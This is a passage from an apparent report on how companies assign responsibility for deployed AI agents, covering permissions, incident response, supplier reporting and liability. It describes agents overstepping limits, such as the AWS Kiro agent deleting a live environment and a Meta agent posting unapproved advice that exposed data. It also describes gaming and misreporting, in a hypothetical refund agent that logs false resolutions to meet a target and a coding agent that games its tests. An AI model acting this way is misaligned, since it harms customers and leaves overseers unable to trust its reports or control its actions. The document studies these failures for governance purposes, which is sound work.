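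Many deployers fall outside both binding regimes. Neither covers a retailer with a refund agent, a software company whose coding agent games its tests, or a hotel chain with a misleading booking assistant, unless the system also does something on the EU's high-risk list. Other laws may make these companies pay for the harm, but Article 26 and the UK regime don't require them to assign anyone to prevent it.

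For such a company, the best available wording is probably NIST's Manage 2.4 for stopping an agent and ISO's clause 10.2 for finding out what went wrong. Both apply even when there is no intruder, but they depend on someone having already written down what the agent was for. That person is likely to be the product manager who also set its target.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent harms outsiders. In AISI's tests, the people at risk included the maintainer of a public software project, who was neither a customer nor an employee. IMDA lists disruption to outside systems among the harms that agents can cause. A security team would probably handle such a case because it looks like an attack, even though it came from inside the organization. But Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system only if there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Pressuring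 a maintainer to accept bad code may not pose such a risk, and the agent might not be a high-risk system.

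## Approving an agent and setting its permissions

An agent can go into use without anyone deciding to use it or deciding what it can access, although most standards and laws on deploying AI assume that someone made both decisions. Its permissions may come from an existing account, which the person who approves the agent may never look at.

### From request to live use

The table lists the steps an agent goes through in a large company and, for each step, one way it can happen without anybody making a decision. The entries are inferences from the departments' usual work.

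| Step | Who normally does it | How it can happen without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A business unit | A supplier adds an agent to software the company already uses |
| Build or buy | Engineering, or IT and purchasing | A trial gradually takes on real work |
| Create an account | IT or security | The builder reuses an account that already works |
| Set permissions | Whoever runs each connected system | The agent gets everything the reused account can do |
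| Sign | Risk staff, security or a senior manager | The signer approves a description of the agent without checking its account |
| Change it later | Product and engineering | Someone connects a new tool and treats it as a routine update |

The retailer's refund agent could pass every approval step, including sign-off, with permissions that nobody chose. Suppose the head of customer service asks for an agent that pays refunds of up to $100. An engineer builds it on a rented model and connects it to the payment system through the account used by finance's nightly refund program, because a new account would take several days to set up. That account can pay refunds of any size and change customers' bank details. The engineer writes the $100 limit into the agent's instructions, and risk staff sign off after reading them.

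Nobody decided that the agent could pay out $5,000 or edit bank details. The $100 limit is only text that the model might ignore. If the payment system blocked larger payments from the agent's account, the limit would hold whatever the model did.

The engineer's shortcut is realistic. When Baron asked IT and security professionals how long it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login, 43% said one to ten days, and only 17% said less than a day. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may become a practical way around this work.

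The same survey asked how companies usually determine what an agent can access. A quarter of respondents said predefined rules or automation logic, 23% said the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% said the agent's own permissions. Another 11% named a shared account, 4% said nobody explicitly limited the access, and 16% were unsure. When an agent gets its user's permissions, it gets permissions the company chose with a person in mind. An employee who is allowed to delete a database will probably hesitate before doing it. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent might not hesitate, and that it can make any change it has permission for almost instantly.

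Companies also assign this decision to different teams. At 28% of organizations, security decides how agents log in and what they can access. Engineering decides at 21%, IT at 19% and specialist identity teams at 9%. Only 9% of respondents reported no clear owner, so Help Net Security's headline, "Who owns AI agent access? At most companies, nobody knows", overstates the result. Organizations may lack rules more often than they lack owners. In a separate survey for Oasis Security, which sells identity software, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 78% of organizations had no policy for creating AI identities, though some may apply their general rules for software accounts.

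### Working under a borrowed identity

An agent can have its own account or use one that belongs to another program or a person. Baron found that 36% of organizations gave agents a dedicated identity, 52% used the identity of an application, 43% used shared accounts, where several programs or people have the same login, and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. The percentages add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer, and many organizations evidently use several of these arrangements.

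When an agent uses someone else's account, it is hard to find out later who acted, because a system's log normally records the account and not who was using it. If a log shows that a developer's account deleted a table of customer orders at 2:14 a.m., the developer may have done it, or an agent the developer started that evening, or an agent a colleague set up months ago with the developer's saved access key. If the account is shared, any other program that uses it could also have deleted the table.

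An investigator would then need a second record, such as the agent's own history of tool calls, and would have to match the times in the two records. If nobody kept that history, the company may have to rely on the developer's memory alone. It could blame an employee who was asleep, or restrict the wrong agent while the one that deleted the table keeps running.

The number of companies in this position is less certain than the headlines suggest. In Baron's survey, 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The Alliance dropped the word "very" when it announced that more than two-thirds could not clearly tell them apart, so its figure may include companies that can do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started it, but only 25% agreed strongly. Strata (2026),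 an identity software company that worked with the Alliance on another survey, reports that 28% can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. These results suggest that most companies can trace some of what their agents do, and perhaps three in ten can do so reliably.

A dedicated account shows that the agent acted but not who told it to, so a useful log would record both the agent and the person it was working for.

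### Agents missing from the list

A company can't check the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. An inventory lists the agents in use, ideally with each one's purpose, owner and permissions. In a WitnessAI survey, 18% of the 210 executives whose organizations were using or piloting agents said all of those agents had been formally inventoried and approved by security.

This is a strict test. A company with 99 approved agents and one unlisted pilot would fail it, and so would a company that lists every agent but has its risk department approve them. The other 82% therefore don't all have many unknown agents. Strata reports a similar figure, 21%, for companies with a real-time inventory, although a company could fail that test just by updating its list weekly.

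WitnessAI's respondents most often named IT and infrastructure (47%) as a place where unsanctioned AI use occurs, ahead of sales and business development (34%) and marketing (33%). This may be because IT staff use more AI than their colleagues, or because they can often create accounts themselves. A marketing manager who wants to connect an agent to the customer database usually has to ask another department, which then has a chance to notice the agent.

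### Amazon's December outage

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lost access to Cost Explorer, a cost-reporting service, in one part of mainland China. AWS engineers had been using Kiro, a coding agent that AWS makes and sells. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the outage.

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the report, engineers let Kiro make some changes, and the agent determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them that engineer's permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineer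 involved didn't need it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions attached to an account, could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

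Both accounts describe an engineer with too much access and a review that AWS made mandatory only after the incident. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

They also disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was about AWS, so it doesn't rule out that an AI tool was involved.

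It is unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer for authorization before the deletion, as Amazon says it does by default before taking any action. If it asked and the engineer agreed, "user error" is a fair description. If someone had turned that default off, the engineer may not have known about the deletion until it was over. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" suggests the default was off, but it comes from one anonymous person.

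### The shopping site in March 2026

Three months later, a similar argument broke out over Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

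Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

That is a stretch. By Amazon's description, an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool, so the tool was part of the cause. It wasn't the whole cause, since a colleague who had read the same wiki page might have given the same advice. The deleted reference isn't conclusive either, because an executive may have wanted to hide an embarrassing pattern, or a colleague may have checked the incidents and found the first draft wrong.

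The two sides also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Roytburg recounts that CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Treadwell also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Extra checks on critical systems that applied whether or not an engineer used AI would be consistent with both Treadwell's note and Amazon's denial.

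Outside databases may keep the first explanation they receive for an incident. The OECD's incident entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), whose text is marked as AI-generated, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-generated code.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right about the permissions. A person or a simple script with the same role could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment, and a narrower role would have prevented the outage regardless of the agent's reasoning. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nothing should have that much access without peer review.

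A case from outside Amazon supports this view. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the live site and years of course data. Grigorev, who was not selling a coding agent, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

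Amazon argues that another tool could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't make the agent's part in it a coincidence. Unlike a script, which deletes what somebody wrote it to delete, an agent may decide to delete something before any person has. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error and replies that no person did. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the outage required both the broad permissions and the agent's choice. Amazon's "not AI" explanation and those of critics who blame only the AI each leave out one of these causes.

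Cloud engineers often delete a faulty environment and rebuild it from a stored configuration, so the agent's choice may not have been strange, though the plan is sensible only for a test system and not for a live service. As with PocketOS, whether this was an ordinary error or an alignment failure depends partly on what information the agent had, and nobody outside Amazon has the evidence to tell.

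It would also help to know how often agents do this. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, and its critics have none either. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that six months after the outage, a paper from AWS itself warned that unsupervised agents tend to cause problems through their own reasoning, which conventional developer tools don't do.

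Amazon could test its claim by giving Kiro the same task and role 100 times in copies of the environment, giving the task to some engineers as well, and comparing how often each deleted the environment. "Any tool" would be a poor explanation if Kiro did so in 30 runs and only one engineer in 50 did, but a much better one if the rates were about the same.

### What each explanation would change

The explanation a company settles on determines which team has work to do. The table applies this to the December outage, and its entries are inferences, except that Amazon did introduce peer review and, according to The Decoder, staff training.

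| Stated cause | Who has to change something | Likely change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's mistake | The engineer and their manager | Training | Another engineer's agent has the same broad access |
| A misconfigured role | Staff who manage accounts | Narrower permissions | An agent makes a destructive choice within its proper permissions |
| No second approval | Engineering management | Mandatory peer review | A busy reviewer approves a plan without reading it closely |
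| The agent's choice | Kiro's product team | A compulsory warning before deletions, or changes to the model | People and other tools keep the broad access |

"User error" is an especially vague label because the engineer used Kiro, but somebody else may have configured the role, and the label could refer to either person's mistake. Training the engineer would not address a mistake the other person made.

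The Decoder thinks Amazon's claim of user error is hard to reconcile with its adding safeguards only after the outages. This criticism seems weak, since peer review is a standard way to catch human mistakes. But adding it only afterward does suggest that AWS's procedures were at fault as well as one engineer. Gaps in checking are common elsewhere too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. It found that 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

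Amazon announced no change to Kiro in its public statement about the December outage. If the agent's choice helped cause the outage, the team best able to make such choices rarer may have had no reason to act. Customers would then have the same agent, and would need better permissions and reviews than AWS had at the time.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in the label. An AWS customer whose Kiro agent deletes something has to decide whether to blame its own engineers or Amazon, and Amazon's account of its own outage favors blaming the engineers. The account may still be true. The Financial Times's sources may have had motives too, since Gizmodo reports that Amazon pressed its engineers to use Kiro when some preferred rival tools.

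### Permissions made for agents

The team that runs Kiro's servers later described a more careful arrangement for one of its own agents in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). The agent investigates alarms and writes a diagnosis, and a person decides what to do about it. Because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, the team can let it read freely and put controls on the remaining 3.1%. This works well for an agent that investigates, but a refund agent has to change records to do its job.

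AWS also previewed controls for agents at its annual conference on December 1, 2026. IAM for Agents gives every agent its own identity and credentials, which could reduce the use of borrowed accounts. Another service finds agents running in a customer's systems, which could help complete inventories. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for".

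That principle alone would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. By both accounts the engineer had too much access, so an agent with the same access would have complied with the principle. A separate identity would have made the logs clearer, but the agent also needed narrower permissions than the engineer's.

Another new AWS service, Greenlight, comes closer. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, the service turns rules that customers write in ordinary language into checks that an agent can't skip, and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within the rules. A rule against deleting a live environment without a second engineer's approval would probably have stopped Kiro, if the system could tell which environments were live.

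KBY Technologies warns that enforcing a rule every time doesn't make it the right rule. The retailer could block its refund agent from closing a ticket until the payment is confirmed. But someone would have to think of that rule before launch, and the product manager, the engineer and the risk reviewer could each reasonably assume that was someone else's job.

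## Noticing, stopping and repairing misbehavior

Rules written before launch will miss some failures, which people then have to handle in an agent that is already running. When a sign of misbehavior appears, people have to decide what kind of case it is, get someone with authority to halt the agent, find out what happened, and change the system. The case may pass through several departments and can stall at any handover.

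| Step | Usual department | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a signal | Engineering or security through alarms, or staff who deal with customers | The software runs normally, so no alarm goes off |
| Classify the case | Whoever receives the signal, often security | There is no attacker, so security closes the case or passes it on as a bug |
| Halt the agent | Engineering, with the business unit's agreement | Nobody is sure who may use the switch |
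| Investigate | Engineering, using logs that security may hold | Records are missing, or the behavior doesn't recur |
| Change the system | Engineering and product, or the supplier | The fix covers one case, and the model is out of reach |

The entries are inferences from the departments' usual work. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) warns that when an incident spans several layers of a system, "triage stalls" unless detection, containment and repair already have owners. It recommends making exactly one party accountable for each activity.

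### The alarm at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report.

An AI agent at Meta gave a wrong answer, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta ranked the event Sev 1, its second-highest severity. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

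The agent at Meta posted without approval and gave bad advice. Neither would normally trigger a security alert, but the data exposure might. The Verge, Engadget and ITPro don't report how Meta discovered the problem. A monitor that tracks access could have caught it, an employee could have come across unfamiliar data, or someone could have noticed the post. The exposure seems more likely than the post to have prompted the alert, because a forum post alone would hardly merit the second-highest severity rating.

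This matters because the advice could have been right. The agent would still have posted without approval, but no data would have been exposed, and Meta might never have recorded an incident. The engineer might have been mildly annoyed but done nothing more, and the agent could have kept posting until one of its answers caused damage.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. A footer identified the author as a bot, and the employee's reply showed they knew it. Clayton said the engineer who followed the advice could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

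This reply is fair about the bad advice, since people post wrong answers on forums all the time and a company should be able to survive one. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. But the reply doesn't address the unapproved post. If the engineer had asked a colleague for a private opinion, the colleague would probably have checked with the engineer before publishing it. As in the dispute over Amazon's outage, the company's explanation identifies something for the employee to change but nothing for the team that built the agent.

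Narrower permissions would have helped only if they had restricted the agent's posting on the forum. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, pointed out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access, as long as a human trusted its output.

### What human approval covers

A person carried out the change that exposed Meta's data, so the exposure could have happened even under a rule requiring human approval for every technical change. In the ISACA poll of audit, security and governance professionals, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said humans step in only when alerted to a possible problem, and 20% did not know.

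The first three answers add up to 73% and all involve some oversight, so ISACA's conclusion that much AI activity appears to happen without human oversight is a little strong. But these kinds of oversight would catch different things. Reviewing a sample of closed tickets could expose the refund agent's false entries, but waiting for an alert would not, because there was none. Approval in advance would help only if the approver compared each ticket with the payment record, and a person who approves hundreds of tickets a day may stop doing that.

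### Deciding what kind of case it is

A newer case at Meta shows that the first sign of a problem may reveal little about it. Muse, the company's AI agent for consumers, has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch in September 2026. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by employees who had noticed Muse behaving oddly. One employee used Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing, and it added the balances of two bank accounts to a message. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else.

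If Muse made up the balances, this was a wrong answer, which engineers would normally handle. If the balances came from another customer's account, it was a leak of personal data, which security and privacy staff would have to treat as urgent. The message looks the same in both cases, and both were plausible, since Reuters also found reports of invented purchases and of chats that seemed meant for other people.

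Another employee was surprised when Muse sent a reminder to answer a message from their sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, which looked like an intrusion into private messages. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. If that explains the reminder, the cause was a choice of default settings, which the product team would be responsible for changing.

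A company can't wait to learn the cause before choosing who responds. It would be safer to give a case like the bank balances to one person immediately, treat it as a leak until someone shows otherwise, and let that person hand it over later. The employees who raised these cases knew where to post and had colleagues who could investigate, but a customer who received a stranger's bank balance might just delete the app without reporting it.

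### What an incident guide covers

An organization without its own procedure can borrow one from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which includes sample procedures, called playbooks, in a format that software can process. Parts of the framework seem to cover misbehavior with no attacker. Its summary lists "unexpected/harmful outputs" and declining accuracy as types of incident, and recommends accepting reports from staff, users and suppliers. A later list includes "Rogue Agentic AI", defined as an agent taking unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when a user types a harmless "thanks".

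But the guide's detailed parts are about attacks. Five of the six sample playbooks deal with poisoned data or injected instructions, and the sixth deals with the abuse of cloud credentials. All five case studies are attacks too. The guide recommends quarterly discussion exercises based on its attack cases, so staff might never rehearse a case like the refund agent's.

The guide's instructions for triage, the first sorting of a case, are a more serious problem because they require responders to confirm that odd behavior is a security incident and then classify it by type of attack. The refund agent's false entries would probably not qualify as a security incident, because nobody had compromised anything. A responder who interpreted the category loosely could file them under "Rogue Agentic AI", but none of the sample playbooks covers what to do next.

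In the sample playbook for prompt injection, software scans the text that reaches the agent. If it finds an injection, the playbook isolates the source or disables the agent, alerts the security team and records an incident. If it finds nothing, the procedure ends without an alert or a record. That is sensible when scanning thousands of ordinary messages. But if a company used the same procedure to examine an agent already known to be misbehaving, and the scan found no injection, the procedure could end without alerting anyone.

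CoSAI's sample responsibility chart would be more useful to the retailer because it applies even when there is no attacker. An AI engineer declares an incident, investigates it and takes the model offline. An "incident commander" is accountable for the declaration and the shutdown, and legal staff give advice before the model goes offline. The chart has no column for the business unit, whose staff would have to tell customers why refunds had stopped. CoSAI advises organizations to adapt the chart, and the retailer could start by adding that column.

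In *When the Playbook Breaks*, a Cloud Security Alliance guide, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) of Deloitte Italy define an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attack methods. They count at least four natural owners for such an incident: the security operations center, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. Without clarity among these four, they warn, "no one responds". They are consultants in the field and did not measure this, but their warning fits the volunteer's dilemma.

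Guides for security teams can reasonably concentrate on attacks. A company could fill most of the gap this leaves by adding one branch to its triage procedure. If responders found no attacker, they would pass the case to a named person, and they could not close their own file until that person accepted it.

### Who can stop it, and how fast

In the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer, so about four in five of those who gave a time chose an hour or less. The poll is better evidence that respondents don't know how long a shutdown would take than that shutdowns are slow.

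In ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026), 59% of European respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Some of those who did not know may work in organizations that can act quickly. For example, a privacy officer may be unaware that an engineer could halt the system in two minutes, though the officer would still need to know which engineer to call. The results therefore don't show that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour in most organizations, as ISACA suggests it could.

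ISACA found that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and only 12% said that it had one and tested it regularly. The true share with a tested process may be somewhat higher, since some of those who did not know could work for organizations that have one. But probably few do, because auditors and security staff are among those most likely to take part in a test.

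How much a slow shutdown matters depends on the failure. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for any shutdown procedure, so only narrower permissions or better backups could have limited the damage. The refund agent made about 60 false entries a week, or roughly one every three hours, so taking an extra hour to stop it would have done very little extra harm. But the problem took three weeks to notice, and by then it had affected about 180 customers.

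Stopping the agent may not stop the harm either. At Meta, an employee had already followed the advice, so switching off the agent would not have closed off the exposed data. Somebody had to find and reverse the employee's change. An emergency plan that covers only switching off the agent would not have included this step.

People may also hesitate to use the switch because a full shutdown is disruptive. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing smaller steps, such as cutting an agent's access to one connected system within minutes while the rest keeps working. The retailer could block its agent from closing tickets but let it keep answering questions. An engineer on call at the weekend might be much more willing to do that than to shut down customer service, because a mistake would do less harm.

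### Finding out what happened

Forty-three percent of respondents had high confidence that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence (ISACA). In Europe, 42% were confident, but only 11% were completely confident. These answers measure confidence rather than skill, and organizations that have never had to explain a serious incident may be overconfident because they don't know how hard it is.

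Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent, because the same input may produce different behavior. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend working mainly from records of the original event. These should include inputs, outputs, tool calls, document searches, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. They also recommend linking the records of agents that work together, so that an investigator can follow one task from start to finish.

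Keeping these records can conflict with privacy rules, since people often type personal data into an agent. If legal staff order engineers to delete the logs after a week but complaints take two weeks to arrive, the evidence will be gone. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest strict access controls, limited retention periods and masking of sensitive details. The company would have to consider late complaints as well as attacks when setting the retention period.

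Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. CoSAI lists resetting a model's memory as one way to contain an incident, and it recommends making copies first. An engineer who clears the refund agent's memory to restore service might erase the only record of how the false entries began.

Even with good records, a deployer will find it easier to explain what the agent did than why. The retailer's logs could show that the agent marked the refund as resolved after the payment service reported an expired card, but they would not prove that the closure target caused this. To test that, engineers could give copies of the agent a batch of refunds to expired cards, include the new instruction in half the runs, and compare the results.

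### What a deployer can change

A deployer can change most of what surrounds a rented model. The table lists the options for the refund agent, and its entries are inferences.

| What the retailer changes | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Delete the line about the closure target | The model can misread or ignore the new text |
| Tools | Let the software close a ticket only after a confirmed payment | The agent makes false entries in exchanges or warranty claims |
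| Permissions | Remove the agent's right to change a ticket's status | Staff have to close every ticket themselves |
| Model or supplier | Move to a newer version or a competitor's model | The new model has different faults |

The retailer usually can't change the model's tendency to make false entries when it has a target to meet, because that tendency comes from training, which the supplier controls. Meghnagi and colleagues include further training among the possible repairs, and some deployers can do this, especially those that run a model whose weights anyone can download. But it takes data and skills that a retailer may not have.

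CoSAI divides the work in much the same way. Suppliers are responsible for making the model robust and for "safety alignment", while customers manage the instructions, filter outputs and detect incidents. Customers are therefore more likely to see an alignment failure, but suppliers are the ones who can repair its source, so someone has to report the failure to the supplier.

Any of these changes can also affect seemingly unrelated behavior. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a standing set of tests that covers both normal tasks and attacks, and rerunning it after every repair. The retailer's tests should include exchanges and warranty claims.

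A few successful tests don't prove that a repair worked. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. If the repair did nothing, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.18, the lowest rate at which agents repeated a mistake in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, ten clean runs would still happen by luck about 14% of the time. Engineers would need 16 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or eight at the highest rate, *p* = 0.33. For a mistake that occurs in 1% of runs, they would need 299.

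### Reporting bad behavior to the supplier

Software companies have long had channels for reporting security flaws, often with rewards called bug bounties. Gaming of targets by an agent may not count as a security flaw, and at least two large suppliers have separate channels for reporting such behavior.

OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty on March 26, 2026. Its older program for security flaws had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new program takes reports of serious misuse or safety problems that would not qualify as security flaws. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports and may pass them to each other, depending on scope and which team owns the problem, so a customer's report is less likely to get lost if it goes to the wrong program.

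The program is less certain to accept the refund case. One of its main scenarios is a prompt injection that reliably hijacks an agent, which requires an attacker. According to SecurityWeek, the rules also cover design flaws in OpenAI's products that could cause material harm. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Adding a missing confirmation screen is an obvious step of that kind, but a model's general tendency to optimize for a score may have no obvious fix.

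Anthropic has an email address where chatbot users and customers who build on its models can report safety issues. It runs its bug bounties separately. In its vulnerability disclosure policy on the platform HackerOne, Anthropic gives another address for safety issues and asks for enough detail to replicate them (Anthropic). This request is reasonable but hard to meet when the behavior appears in only a fifth of runs. A useful report would include the model version, the full instructions, the tool calls, the number of runs and how many failed. The report may contain customers' data, so legal staff may have to approve it before engineers can send it.

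Reporting the problem to the supplier doesn't guarantee a change to the model. The supplier trains it for many customers and must consider whether a fix for one would make it worse for others. The supplier could also reply, with some justification, that the retailer's line about the closure target set off the false entries. The retailer would then delete the line and the refunds would probably go through, but the next company to write a similar line could have the same trouble.

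## Who is held responsible after harm

When a supplier can't or won't change its model, the deployer still has to deal with anyone the model harms. Courts and tribunals usually treat the company as a whole, so it is mainly people inside the company who ask which department let the harm happen. The results of experiments from 2026 on this question seem to contradict each other.

### The Air Canada chatbot

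Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after the trip.

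Moffatt paid full price, applied for the discount on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

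Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another,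 or to check them against each other. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, which is narrower than a rule that companies must always pay for a chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal did not examine how the airline had tested it. A company that could show that it regularly checked its chatbot's answers might have a better defense. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been an older, scripted system.

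The case carries little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small claims. Even so, the case remains a standard reference. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026), by lawyers at the South African firm Webber Wentzel, for example, discusses the same C$812 dispute.

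### A larger case in Munich

On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

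Google's argument resembles Air Canada's about the bereavement page and failed for a similar reason. Accepting it would also put a heavy burden on users. Webber and Newkirk (2026) point out in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A traveller might think to check an airline's policy page, but a shopper whose refund is marked as paid can't inspect the retailer's payment records.

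The Munich case is less helpful on how a supplier and a deployer should share the blame, because Google was both. A hotel that rents a model for its booking assistant may want to argue that the model was at fault. Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, thinks the hotel would still be responsible for whatever the assistant told its guests. He cites an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is responsible for the human writers it hires. Their argument is about what the law should be, but it fits both rulings. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) adds that regulators and insurers, as well as courts, are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

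### What the supplier's contract leaves with the customer

Contracts for rented models usually resemble those for other business software. The supplier doesn't promise that the output will be accurate, and the customer is responsible for checking it before relying on it. The supplier also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps its total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Many large suppliers do agree to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Big customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and courts may refuse to enforce a cap, for example after deliberate wrongdoing.

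Suppose the retailer with the refund agent pays $40,000 a year for its model, and the false entries cost it $200,000 in claims and legal fees. Even if the retailer proved that the model was at fault, a liability cap of one year's model fees would leave it to cover at least $160,000.

The contract settles only how the supplier and the retailer divide the loss. The shopper who never received a refund didn't sign it, so they can claim against the retailer regardless of its terms. Copyright protection wouldn't help, since the claim isn't about the agent copying anything.

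### Liability without a department

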